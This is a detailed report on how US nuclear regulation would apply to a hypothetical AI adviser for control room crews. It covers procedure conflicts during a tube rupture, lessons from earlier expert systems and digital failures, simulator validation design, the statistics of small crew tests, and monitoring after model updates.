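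Real tube ruptures have exposed problems with procedures too. After one at Palo Verde Unit 2 on March 14, 1993, an NRC inspection team found that the release had posed no threat to the public. The team's main findings concerned how effective the emergency procedures were and how the crew had used them. That July the agency sent plants a notice, still listed in NRC's *Information Notices*, about weaknesses in emergency procedures that a tube rupture had revealed.

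### Who decides

The supervisor in command of the crew, a senior operator, decides when the crew switches procedures, and nothing in the rules gives software any authority over that decision. The shift technical advisor may disagree with the supervisor but cannot overrule them. The supervisor is therefore responsible for the decision but can still be wrong, as the one at Halden was.

Procedures leave the supervisor more choice than they might seem to. At the home plant of the 14 Halden crews, operators could depart from a step with the supervisor's approval, and a crew that thought it was in the wrong procedure could start E-0 again. Supervisors at that plant also called short meetings during an emergency, which the NRC notes is not standard practice in the United States. A US crew that wanted to debate the adviser's ranking would probably have to do it while reading steps aloud.

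A separate provision covers actions that the plant's licence doesn't allow. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its technical specifications in an emergency without asking the NRC first, when it must act immediately to protect the public. A 2008 notice from the NRC explains that a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve such a departure. The new Part 53 contains a parallel provision, and the eCFR text sets out the conditions:

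- there is an emergency, and the action is reasonable;
- the public's health and safety need the action immediately;
- no action that the licence allows, and that would give adequate or equivalent protection, is immediately apparent.

Part 53 also lets a generally licensed reactor operator approve the departure, but that category of operator does not exist at the older plant in the example.

In the tube rupture, the supervisor would not normally need this provision. The tube rupture procedure is approved, and E-0 directs the crew to it when a steam generator's level rises out of control. The plant's own rules for using procedures would govern the judgement to move to it a few minutes early because the adviser and the level both indicate a rupture.

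If the adviser's diagnosis instead implied an action that the technical specifications forbid, the supervisor would have to meet every condition in the list. The last would usually not be met, because with E-0 open the crew nearly always has an allowed action that protects the core. A high percentage on a screen also does not establish that there is an emergency. If the supervisor relied on the adviser alone and it proved wrong, the action would be hard to defend as reasonable when a meter in the control room could have contradicted the diagnosis.

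### Rules for a conflict

The owner should decide how to resolve conflicts before installing the adviser, because otherwise each crew will make up its own rule during an accident. The simplest rule is that the procedure always prevails. Crews practise E-0 many times a year, it protects the core without requiring a diagnosis, and the Idaho operators chose to return to it. The rule also leaves no doubt about what to do when the crew is busiest. But a procedure can depend on a failed instrument as easily as software can. Half the Halden crews took more than 25 minutes while using procedures, and under this rule an adviser that had detected the rupture at minute 10 would not have helped them.

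The adviser could instead stop giving advice when the reactor trips. The supervisor would then never face two different next steps, and the software could still help with the slower faults that come before a trip. But the crew would still remember the advice it had already read. In all three versions of the timeline, the last ranking before the trip put a leak inside containment first, and at Halden most crews kept their first hypothesis to the end. The rule would also remove the correct advice that appeared at minute 10 in two of the versions. An owner who chose this rule should probably stop the advice earlier, at the first sign that a trip is likely, or have the crew say aloud when they open E-0 that they are setting aside the adviser's last answer.

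A third rule would let the crew act on the adviser's recommendation only after an independent check. The check has to use a reading that the adviser doesn't use and that could prove it wrong. In the tube rupture, the crew could phone someone in the plant to sample generator B or measure radiation beside its steam line with a hand-held instrument. One such call changed a crew's mind at Halden. Unlike the other two rules, this one gives some protection against faults in shared sensors.

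Samples take time, and two Halden crews asked for them but never followed up. The owner could name the person who must call back and the exact time by which they must do it. Also, the more plant data the adviser uses, the fewer independent readings are left to check it against. The owner could keep one or two measurements out of the model, though this would make it somewhat less accurate.

For a reference tool, it seems best that the crew follow the procedure in any action on the plant, but be required to make one named check when the adviser's advice conflicts with it. If the check supports the adviser, the crew should be required to go back to the diagnostic steps of E-0. In the timeline, the crew would ask for a sample at minute 10. If the adviser was wrong, the crew would lose little more than the sampler's time.

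The credited adviser cannot work under that rule, because it has to get the crew out of E-0 early. Even the correct version would miss the proposed limit of 15 minutes. It does not rank the rupture first until minute 10, and the crew then needs three minutes to check the suggestion and six to close the valves, so they finish at minute 19. With E-0 alone, the crew would transfer at minute 20 and finish at minute 26, within the existing limit of 30. The owner's figure of 11 minutes came from trials in which the radiation monitors worked, so a reviewer should ask to see the same trials with the monitors failed.

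## Experience from systems already in use

The owner of the hypothetical plant can also collect evidence by finding out what happened when other crews used similar equipment. The NRC expects this operating experience review early in a project, while its lessons can still change the design. Records from working plants show how equipment failed in ways that no experimenter scripted, and how operators responded.

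### What the owner has to collect

In section 3 of NUREG-0711, the NRC asks the owner to identify the earlier systems behind the new design, describe the human factors problems they had, and explain how the design avoids those problems while keeping the good features. The owner should also review relevant NRC notices and event reports, and interview plant staff about transients, accidents and failed displays. For each important human action, the owner records when crews have had to perform it, whether they succeeded, and what helped them. An owner modifying an existing control room can concentrate on what is changing and draw on the plant's corrective action programme, its log of problems and fixes.

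One criterion covers computerised operator support systems, which are much like the AI adviser. If the design includes one, the owner should describe the human factors problems that come with using it. If the earlier plants did not use the technology, the owner should look at any other facility that already does, nuclear or not.

The search will produce few close matches. The adviser's predecessor is the crew's own diagnosis with E-0, not an older machine. Some earlier systems provide an extra screen for emergencies or recommend a procedure, but no commercial plant seems to have combined these features with a learned model.

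### The safety parameter display

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to install a safety parameter display system, which helps operators judge the plant's safety quickly during an emergency. It gathers a small set of readings on functions such as core cooling and containment, and leaves the diagnosis to the crew. Like the adviser, it was an extra screen added to an older control room without changing the panels. The NRC also told plants to train operators to handle accidents both with and without it, which would be a sensible rule for the adviser too.

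The NRC approved the requirement for safety parameter display systems in 1980 and began auditing installed systems in 1985. By 1988 it had carried out about 50 audits. According to *Safety parameter display systems*, an NRC article looking back after ten years, about 70 per cent of the systems that utilities had declared operational did not meet at least one basic requirement. The auditors found no serious safety concerns.

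In April 1989 the NRC wrote to plant owners about problems with their safety parameter displays. The letter, *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (NRC, 1989), listed only 12 units with a fully satisfactory display. It gave the owners of nearly all the others 90 days to certify that their displays met the requirements, promise to fix them, or explain why they could do neither. The NRC sent the letter with *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (NUREG-1342; Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989), which described designs the staff had accepted and features they had rejected, and why. The requirements were not especially hard to meet, since the NRC had written them in general terms and said that a fairly simple display would do.

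These audits are a discouraging precedent for an AI adviser. Utilities had judged their own displays ready for use, and outside auditors found that most were wrong about at least one requirement. The owner of a reference tool would make a similar judgement under section 50.59, and an inspector might never sample the record. The audits compared designs with requirements, though, so they don't show whether crews with a poor display made worse decisions.

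### Expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s

*Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Uhrig, 1989) cites a count of 287 rule-based expert systems for the electric power industry, 145 of them in the United States. Most of those in operation were used outside the control room, for jobs such as planning refuelling, and only a few interacted directly with operators.

The system most similar to the adviser ran at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, which made material for nuclear weapons and have since closed. Du Pont connected a program to 235 alarm annunciators. The program matched patterns of alarms to known malfunctions, then showed operators a diagnosis and the procedure to follow. Uhrig reports that Du Pont had used it successfully for several years, but doesn't say how often the diagnosis was wrong or how often operators rejected it.

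The NRC sponsored one of the few trials of such aids with reactor operators. The aid, called a response tree, was designed to help them find a working path through a piping system when parts of it had failed. In the trial, 28 operators had to get coolant into a simulated reactor and stop its temperature rising. *Response tree evaluation* reports no improvement in performance with the aid. The Idaho laboratory that ran the project also used the response-tree idea to build a touch-screen expert system that assessed the reactor after an accident and recommended actions. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* describes further experiments comparing operators with and without that system.

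The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation, went further with its Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System, which read plant data, suggested which emergency procedures applied, and tracked the steps operators had taken. *Testing an expert system* (Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues, 1988) describes measuring control room crews on simulators with and without it. In 1989 it was being tested at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan. A version for boiling water reactors had 601 rules and took in 380 plant readings every eight seconds. EPRI's report on that version, *Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)*, calls it a useful training tool and explains how utilities could verify their own copies. EOPTS does not appear to have become standard equipment in US control rooms.

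Regulators had prepared for wider use of expert systems. The NRC and EPRI jointly paid for *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*, a multi-volume guide by Mirsky, Hayes and Miller on testing such systems, at about the time the NRC was writing its 18 interface guidelines for knowledge-based systems.

Uhrig's paper suggests that utilities held back because no one had settled how to approve expert systems that might interact with safety systems. A program that reasons under uncertainty can have too many possible states to test exhaustively. Uhrig also worried that users would come to depend on such programs and ignore conflicting instrument readings. The NRC was then developing an expert system for its own operations centre, and planned to guard against undue reliance by making the person who ran it just one participant in the discussion of an accident.

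The objection about testing is stronger for a learned model, because an engineer could at least read the 601 rules. But the history is mostly evidence about cost, approval and confidence. Utilities could have rejected a good aid for those reasons, so the history doesn't show that operators would have used one badly.

The Beznau plant in Switzerland brought computerised emergency procedures into its control room with a system called Compro, which guides operators through the written steps and shows the relevant readings beside them. According to NS Energy, the plant used Compro for simulator training from 1997, and the Swiss regulator approved it for the control room in 2000.

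In one simulator study described by the NRC, computerised emergency procedures let one or two people do work that had taken three, while the supervisor concentrated on planning and diagnosis. When the software failed, the crews went back to paper and to three people, and managed well. However, they were still new to the software, and the failure came early in the scenario. Crews who had used the software for ten years might find it much harder to return to paper, and the same would apply to crews who lost a credited AI adviser after long use.

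### When digital equipment fails

NUREG/CR-7264, the December 2025 report that supplied the interface guidelines for degraded conditions, is the best collection of real failures for an owner to start from. The NRC chose the subject after 14 outside experts ranked 64 research questions on new plant technology and put failing instruments and controls in the top group. The researchers examined eight events at US plants and recorded which part of the equipment failed, which part of the interface it affected, and which operator tasks suffered. They also drew on earlier reviews of other events. The table shows four cases from the report.

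| Event | What failed | What the operators saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| A plant in a 1996 review | The alarm computer locked up after a keyboard entry made with a switch in the wrong position | Alarm tiles stayed dark for over an hour, until an operator noticed an alarm on a separate printer with no lit tile to match |
| St. Lucie Unit 2, June 2006 | Software calculated the feedwater flow slightly too low | The power reading was too low, and an operator raised power above the licensed limit |
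| North Anna Unit 2, June 2007 | A diode failed on a logic card in the protection system | Safety injection started for no reason, and the crew could reset only one of its two trains |
| Perry, November 2007 | A power supply for the digital feedwater controls had weakened | Its status light looked normal, and the crew knew nothing until the feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor tripped |

The North Anna crew recognised the false start within minutes but did not know why half of it would not reset. While the signal persisted, a relief valve opened about 50 times, and 2,800 gallons of reactor coolant ended up in the containment basement. Staff had to work some valves by hand, and the technicians' troubleshooting sheet left the safety logic in the wrong configuration. No written procedure covered a signal that the crew could not reset from the control room.

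The St. Lucie event is the closest example of an adviser giving wrong advice. Software combined instrument readings into a wrong conclusion, and an operator acted on it. It is unclear whether this was automation bias, because the NRC doesn't say in its short account whether anything else in the control room showed the reactor's true power.

In the alarm failure, the crew missed the problem while it relied on the alarm tiles, and found it when a separate device did not match them. That supports keeping one or two measurements out of the adviser's model. At Dresden Unit 2, a failed sensor showed a relief valve as closed after it had stuck open, a fault much like the one at Three Mile Island.

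Digital failures are also fairly common. One analysis in the report counted 385 in five years of event reports, 8 per cent of all reports filed, and about a third of the failures involved the operators' interface. Another, covering 20 years, found that plants discovered most defects within one or two fuel cycles (roughly two to four years) of installing the equipment. An AI adviser retrained every year might never get past the period when most defects are found.

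### AI tools at US plants in late 2026

US plants have taken up AI quickly this year, mainly to find and prepare documents. In August the California company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), working with EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety organisation. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two tools. One uses NRC guides and industry standards to answer questions, and the other searches reports of past events by meaning instead of keyword. An owner could reasonably use the search tool to start an operating experience review. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the companies that tried NIVA during a six-month pilot.

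Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported a joint statement by the industry groups that NIVA is the first platform of its kind open to all their member plants. The article said the tool helps "plant operators" work through large numbers of documents, but that phrase can also mean the companies that run plants.

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that vendors had offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors this year and that most had accepted. The magazine wrote of integrating AI into "operations", but its examples are further from the control room than that word suggests. Nuclearn, which has more than 65 US partners, sells software that searches a plant's databases so that staff can file documents with the government faster or find out how someone solved an old problem,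 according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same article.

Diablo Canyon in California installed an earlier Atomic Canyon product, Neutron, after an announcement in November 2024. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that a plant manager compared Neutron to a "copilot" but said it was not a "decision-maker", and estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching records. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, has said that AI will not make operating decisions at plants in either the short or the long term.

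Statements that a tool does not make decisions don't distinguish it from the hypothetical adviser, which would not make them either. It is more useful to ask whether the tool reads live plant data and whether the crew sees its answer while something is going wrong. The vendors describe NIVA as working from documents, and Neutron as connected to a plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

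As of early December 2026, no US plant appears to use an AI tool that advises licensed operators during a transient. A few projects come closer to this than document search does. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and planned to start a pilot by the end of the year. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to simulators for training operators and analysing their performance. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined a diagnostic program called PRO-AID with generative AI to explain faults to operators more clearly. The Argonne work is still research.

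A plant could have a reference tool that few outsiders know about, because an owner who screens out a change under section 50.59 does not normally have to report it. Someone on shift could also describe a puzzling alarm to a document search tool. Using the answer to respond to the alarm would bring the tool inside Bye's control loop.

### Counting wrong advice in plant records

If plants installed the adviser, their records would give only a rough estimate of how often crews follow it when it is wrong. Suppose 50 reactors each have one trip a year and the adviser names the wrong fault in 5 per cent of trips. These figures are invented, and most US reactors have less than one trip a year. In ten years there would be 500 trips and 25 wrong diagnoses. If crews followed two of them, the observed rate would be 8 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 26 per cent.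 A single plant would have, on average, one wrong diagnosis every 20 years.

Rare accidents would contribute almost nothing, because at the hypothetical rate used earlier, four tube ruptures in 1,000 reactor-years, the 50 reactors would have two in the decade, and the adviser would probably get both right.

Even this count is complete only if someone recorded every wrong diagnosis. A plant has to report a reactor trip, but the report might not mention the screen if the crew glanced at a wrong ranking, ignored it and carried on with E-0. It might also leave out wrong advice that the crew followed without harm. Reports are most likely to include the cases where following the advice made things worse, and nobody could calculate a rate without the others.

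Records from NIVA and similar tools will accumulate much faster because staff use them every day. They could show whether people open the source document behind an answer, and whether they check less often after six months of good answers. But an engineer at a desk can take an hour to check a reference, while the crew in the tube rupture example had three minutes.

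## Testing crews with the adviser, and watching them afterwards

Plants would record too few wrong diagnoses to learn from, so the owner has to stage them in a simulator. The formal method is integrated system validation, which uses performance tests to check whether crews can run the plant safely with the whole design, including equipment, software, procedures and training. Earlier simulator trials help designers choose between screens. Validation comes at the end, and an adviser is not ready for it while its model is still changing. Validation also follows the guideline check, and the NRC wants the owner to resolve the significant discrepancies from that check first.

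### Which changes need a validation

A modification needs validation if it may change what operators do, change how demanding the work is, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could make crews perform worse. The owner can skip validation if the changes to tasks are minor and should have little or no effect on workload or error. The adviser needs validation because someone has to read each suggestion, check it and weigh it against E-0. This applies to both the reference tool and the credited adviser, but if the owner has screened out the reference tool under section 50.59, no reviewer will ask for a test or for monitoring afterwards.

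Some owners validate only changes to safety systems. Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish company Tecnatom thinks this may be too narrow, because other changes can also alter tasks and degrade performance. Trueba Alonso made this point in a paper for a 2015 workshop of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which published it in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017).

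A recent example is Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, where Constellation is replacing several analog safety systems with one digital protection system. *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report* (Hunton, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in February 2023 at Idaho National Laboratory's simulator. One team had designed the displays and a separate team tested them. The scenarios were deliberately harder than required, with several unlikely failures at once. According to the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), the licence amendment that approved the project in January, a minimum-size crew ran nine scenarios and finished every important action in time while NRC staff watched. The full validation, with operators who have had the updated training, was still to come.

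### The crews and the simulator

Test participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should resemble the plant's operators in experience, age and qualifications. They should practise with the new equipment until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for their skill. The people running the test must never have worked on the design, which would rule out the engineers who built the adviser.

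The exclusions are a problem for a small plant. A one-reactor site might have five or six crews. If two compare early versions of the screen and another takes part in the pilot test the NRC also wants, only two or three remain eligible. An owner who wanted eight would have to borrow the rest from a plant with a nearly identical control room.

The simplest way to satisfy the NRC on the simulator is to use one that meets the industry standard for operator training. The simulator must reproduce the whole control room, including panels that no scenario needs, because a neighbouring display can affect how operators use the one under test. Noise, lighting and the delay before a reading updates should also match the plant. NUREG-0711 cites the 2009 edition of the standard, and an April 2026 draft guide would endorse the 2018 edition, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant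 Operator Training Simulators* (2026).

These criteria concern what operators see and hear. An AI adviser also needs realistic input, and simulated readings are usually cleaner than real ones, which drift, get stuck, and are missing while sensors are being calibrated. If the model learned from the same simulator that the owner uses for the test, it will probably perform better in the test than at the plant. The owner could reduce this gap by adding noise and sensor faults recorded at the plant to the simulated readings.

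### Six staged accidents

The NRC wants scenarios that vary in the state of the plant, the kind of task and the conditions known to cause mistakes, and it will not accept a promise to write them later. It also warns owners against filling the sample with events that always end well or are easy to set up, and with textbook accidents that fit the procedures neatly. The NRC and EPRI developed a method for choosing validation scenarios for an earlier generation of advisory software and applied it to two expert systems used by utilities.

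For the hypothetical adviser, the sample might look like this:

| Event | What the adviser does | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Tube rupture, all instruments working | Right, well ahead of E-0 | The credited action, against its time limit |
| Tube rupture, radiation monitors failed | Wrong: ranks a leak inside containment first | Procedures do not settle the diagnosis, and the software shares the failed sensors |
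| Tube rupture in generator B, with an electrical bus lost | Wrong: names generator A at 90 per cent | High workload, built to provoke the most harmful error |
| Leak inside containment after an hour of steady running | Late: right only after the crew has chosen a procedure | Workload jumps from very low to high |
| Steam line break | Missing: the screen goes blank two minutes after the trip | Software failure and a return to the old way of working |
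| Slow loss of reactor water, too small to set off an alarm | Missing: lists no fault | Whether anyone finds what the adviser left out |

Each crew handles all six events twice, once with the adviser and once with its screen off. With eight crews, that makes 96 runs. The owner disguises the repeats by changing the generator, the starting power and the minor faults around the main one. For each event, half the crews have the adviser on the first run and half on the second, and the order of events varies from crew to crew. The NRC prefers this balancing to random assignment, which evens out differences only when there are many crews.

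The test also needs routine faults, such as a failed pump, that the adviser handles correctly. Even with four such faults per crew, the adviser would fail in some way in half the runs where it is switched on, far more often than at a plant. Crews would grow wary, as Manzey's students did after seeing one failure. The most useful result is therefore each crew's first encounter with wrong advice, which should come before the other failures. That gives eight good observations out of 96 runs, split between two events.

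The test's realism depends partly on the people who play the rest of the plant. When a crew phones for a sample from generator B, the tester should wait as long as real sampling would take, then answer from a script. Ideally, the testers who talk to the crew would not know whether the advice in that run is right, since a slight hesitation on the phone could give it away.

The whole programme would take most of a week per crew. In another paper for the NEA workshop, Nathan Lau of Virginia Tech gives five weeks a year as an example of US operators' simulator training time, so the test would take a substantial part of it.

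### What counts as passing

Pass/fail measures are used to decide whether the design is acceptable, while diagnostic measures help to explain why crews did well or badly. The owner has to say in advance which measures are which and justify the criterion for each. The criterion can come from an engineering analysis (a requirement), an accepted existing system (a benchmark), many earlier systems (a norm) or expert judgement. The point allowance in the table is invented.

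| Aspect | Measure | Criterion | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | Minutes from rupture to isolating the damaged generator, all instruments working | 15 or less with the adviser (requirement) | Pass/fail |
| Task errors | Isolating a healthy generator, or leaving E-0 on the adviser's word without the named check | None in any run (requirement) | Pass/fail |
| Situation awareness | Right answers, straight after the run, about what failed and which readings show it | No more than 5 points below the same crew without the adviser (benchmark) | Diagnostic |
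| Workload | Each operator's NASA-TLX rating | No higher than in the plant's hardest existing training scenario (benchmark) | Diagnostic |

The 15-minute limit would not suit the rupture with failed monitors, because in the earlier timeline the crew would reach isolation only at about minute 19, even with correct advice. If the safety analysis does not assume failed monitors, the owner could instead require that crews be no slower with the adviser than without it.

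An owner could also game the blank-screen test by choosing an easy accident for it. In the table, the screen goes blank during a steam line break, where no credited time depends on the adviser. In a tube rupture, crews with only E-0 would take about 22 minutes and miss the limit. The owner would naturally prefer the steam line break, so the reviewer should ask for the tube rupture too, unless the plant has a backup for the adviser.

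If awareness is only a diagnostic measure, a crew could isolate the right generator in 11 minutes with little idea of why it was the right one, and the design would still pass. The NRC's test objectives include effective situation awareness and acceptable workload as well as speed, so a reviewer has grounds to insist that a large enough drop in awareness counts as a failure.

If one crew isolates the wrong generator, the owner records a human engineering discrepancy and has to resolve it before the NRC accepts the design. The cause might be the screen, the training or a flaw in the test. The owner would normally test the fix the same way the problem was found, in this case with crews in the simulator. Those crews should not have seen the scenarios before, and the plant may have no such crews left. Several small discrepancies around the same task can add up to a serious one, so the owner has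 to assess them together.

### How little eight crews can prove

Let *p* be the chance that a crew fails the test. If crews are independent, the chance that all eight pass is (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31.

So a perfect score from eight crews is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a design that fails almost one crew in three. The same formula gives the limit for other numbers of crews:

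| Crews, all passing | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Getting 59 passes in a row would take all the crews from roughly ten one-reactor plants. If one crew failed, the owner would need 93 crews in total to support the same claim. The stricter test would also reject some good designs. An adviser that misled only one crew in 100 would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure among 59 crews.

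At Limerick, one crew passed all nine events it faced. This shows that the tasks are feasible but not how much crews differ. Even if nine crews had each passed the same event, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28 per cent.

The NRC's method assumes the design is unacceptable until testing shows otherwise. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues explained in *Integrated System Validation* (1997) that if the method assumed the design was acceptable, a small, noisy test would favour the owner because it would seldom find a problem. They thought a formula was unlikely to settle how many crews to test and left the number to judgement, based on how much crews vary and how far the plant's response depends on them.

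The comparison with and without the adviser has the same weakness. Suppose that, with the radiation monitors failed, the eight crews take one minute longer on average with the adviser, and the difference between a crew's two runs has a standard deviation of five minutes. The 95 per cent interval for the average effect then runs from about three minutes faster to five minutes slower. The owner could truthfully report no significant difference even though the adviser might be slowing crews by five minutes. Lau says full-scope studies typically need more than 10 data points per condition to detect a medium-sized difference. They usually need more to show that two conditions are equivalent, which is closer to what the owner wants to claim.

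Times carry more information than passes. If eight crews isolate the generator in 11 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two, all of them may well pass. But if times follow a bell curve, the standard calculation puts the limit that covers 95 per cent of crews, at 95 per cent confidence, at

11 + 3.19 × 2 ≈ 17.4 minutes,

which is past the deadline. With a standard deviation of 1.2 minutes the limit is 14.8, and eight crews would support a claim that needs 59 simple passes. An owner with consistent crews and a wide margin can therefore prove a good deal with a small test.

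That method fails for wrong advice because the times would not follow a bell curve. A crew that catches the error might finish in 20 minutes and a crew that believes the advice in 45, with few crews finishing in between. If eight crews all caught the error, their times could not be used to estimate how long a ninth crew would take if it believed the advice.

### Benchmarks, expert judgement and their critics

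No plant can run 59 crews, so the owner needs other evidence, and the best source is probably the training that crews already do. Lau proposes that plants record performance in ordinary simulator sessions in a standard form, building on an NRC-linked research programme called SACADA. Ten years of records from simulated tube ruptures without the adviser would show how much crews' performance normally varies, so a reviewer could tell whether a 14-minute run is unusual. These records would establish performance without the adviser much better than eight runs with its screen dark, but they could not show how crews respond to the adviser's mistakes.

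Expert observers can notice things that response times don't show, such as a supervisor reading out the adviser's top fault before asking for the instrument readings. Lau warns that observers' errors are probably not constant, and suggests that they may judge familiar accidents more accurately than events beyond the plant's design basis. If so, their judgement is weakest in unfamiliar accidents, where the adviser is most likely to be wrong. The choice of scenarios also depends on experts, because there is no formal method for working out what share of all possible accidents a given set covers.

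Simulator tests also overstate how well crews perform. O'Hara and colleagues note that operators in a simulator know something is about to happen, face no conflict between safety and producing power, and may avoid risks because people are watching. Crews testing an AI adviser would also know that it is being tested, which should make them check its advice more carefully than they would on a quiet night shift. The NRC therefore wants the owner to leave a margin because performance will vary more in the plant than in tests.

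Others object to leaving so much to one test at the end. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* contrasts that practice with ordinary user-centred design, in which designers evaluate prototypes early and often. It proposes using the early results in a safety case, a structured argument that the design is safe. Trueba Alonso points out that a serious problem found at the very end can be very difficult to fix because of the cost and delay. According to NEA (2019), many experts at the 2015 workshop saw validation in several stages as one of the most promising answers, although nobody had formally defined it at the time. NEA (2021) describes an earlier panel of five experts that ranked validation first among 11 topics on which the NRC needed better guidance.

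Testing in stages works well for a display, since a layout that confused nobody in the first stage is likely to confuse nobody in the third. It works less well for a learned model, because the designers may retrain it between stages. If they do, the early crews will have tested a different adviser, and only the findings about the screen and the checking routine will still apply.

### From the simulator to the control room

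After validation, the owner has to confirm that the installed system matches the one tested. For a switch or a meter, this means comparing the panel with the drawings. For an AI adviser, it should mean checking that the model file, the surrounding software and the list of sensors are the same, and that each sensor's units are right. The owner should also run the same set of stored accidents through the adviser in the simulator and in the control room and compare its rankings, since two swapped inputs might not be noticeable on the screen.

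The adviser could run on live plant data for several months before any crew sees it, while engineers compare its rankings with what turned out to be wrong with the plant. This would expose problems with noisy or missing readings at no risk to operators. The screen should stay hidden during this time. The NRC warns that operators may use equipment that is not yet in service, either by accident or because they do not know this, and wants owners to mark such equipment clearly.

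When old and new equipment stay side by side, the NRC also wants the owner to deal with any differences in what they show. It notes that some operators may prefer the old equipment and others the new, which would hurt teamwork. With the adviser, the shift technical advisor could rely on the screen while the supervisor ignores it. The owner should finish training every operator before the adviser goes into service, and should have a plan for monitoring the first months of use, including unexpected effects on teamwork.

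### Trust after a year

Crews will have used the adviser for perhaps a few weeks before the validation, so the test cannot show how carefully they will check its suggestions after a year of correct ones. The NRC does not intend plants to repeat the full validation periodically. It relies on human performance monitoring, the last of the twelve elements, to show that the validation's conclusions still hold. The plant's owner tracks how well operators perform, with more detail for actions that matter more to safety, and looks for the cause when performance slips. This monitoring can be part of operator training and the plant's corrective action programme.

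The unannounced wrong suggestions in simulator training could also be used to monitor how often crews follow the adviser's wrong advice. If six crews each meet one every three months, the plant has 24 observations a year. Suppose crews followed wrong advice 5 per cent of the time when the adviser was new. The owner could decide to investigate if crews follow it four or more times in a year. If the rate had not changed, that would happen by chance in about 3 per cent of years. If the rate had risen to 20 per cent, the owner would have about a 74 per cent chance of noticing within a year. Smaller rises would take longer to detect.

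Simulated steam generator tube ruptures with the adviser's screen off would show whether crews are losing the ability to diagnose without it. A slow rise in crews' times from 22 minutes to 28 would matter a great deal to a plant whose only backup is the E-0 procedure.

Simulator sessions show what crews can do when they know someone is testing them. To show what crews do on shift, the software could record each suggestion and how long the crew took to accept or reject it. If operators spent two minutes checking a suggestion in the first month and 15 seconds in the twelfth, the owner would have an early warning that they might be checking less carefully. They might also have learned where to look, so an instructor would have to watch a few checks to find out. These records would cover almost only routine faults, and a crew might still take more care in a real emergency. The NRC accepts this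 kind of compromise and says that an owner who cannot measure performance under accident conditions should use the closest information available.

### Retesting after a model update

An update can make the adviser more accurate and still make crews less safe for a while. For example, a model might be right on 95 of 100 simulated accidents, and an update might correct four of its five mistakes but add two new ones, making it right on 97. But the crews have learned which accidents the old version got wrong, and the two new mistakes are in accidents where they have come to trust it. The NRC wants validations of modifications to test for a related problem it calls negative transfer, in which habits from old equipment cause errors with new equipment.

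How much the owner should repeat depends on what has changed. A sensible scheme might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the screen | The guideline check, and a short crew trial if the change affects how operators check advice |
| Retraining, with the same faults, inputs and screen | A replay of all stored accidents through both versions, then crew runs for any important accident where the answer changes |
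| New inputs or new types of fault | The replay, the task analysis, operator training and crew runs for the accidents affected |
| A different rule for when crews may act on the advice, or a much shorter time limit | The full validation |

The replay needs no operators, so the owner can test the software thousands of times and save the few available crews for cases where the new version behaves differently. If the new version names the right generator in all of 3,000 simulated ruptures, its error rate on similar ruptures is below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If it gives the same answers at the same moments in every stored accident, the earlier crew results should still apply to those accidents, but they may not apply to accidents that aren't stored.

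Crew evidence is much harder to rebuild. One plant with 24 training observations a year would need about two and a half years to collect 59, and an annual update would set the count back each time. Eight plants sharing one version would collect 59 in about four months. This is a good reason to update rarely and to have several plants use the same model.

NRC guidance does not specify any of this. Owners must compare the installed design with the validated one. On a strict reading, a retrained model is no longer the validated design, so every update would need fresh evidence. On a looser reading, the validation still applies because the screen and its purpose have not changed. Either reading is defensible, and the monitoring criteria do not specify how much a model can change before its test results no longer apply. The organisers of the 2015 workshop had already listed a similar question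 as open: how to decide whether changes to procedures, training or an interface after a validation need further tests.

The NRC could use a licence condition to control updates to a credited adviser. At Limerick it added a condition requiring Constellation to finish certain equipment tests before the first reactor restarts with the new system. A condition for the adviser could name the approved version, list the accidents to replay after each update, and state which changes in the adviser's answers would require crews to return to the simulator.
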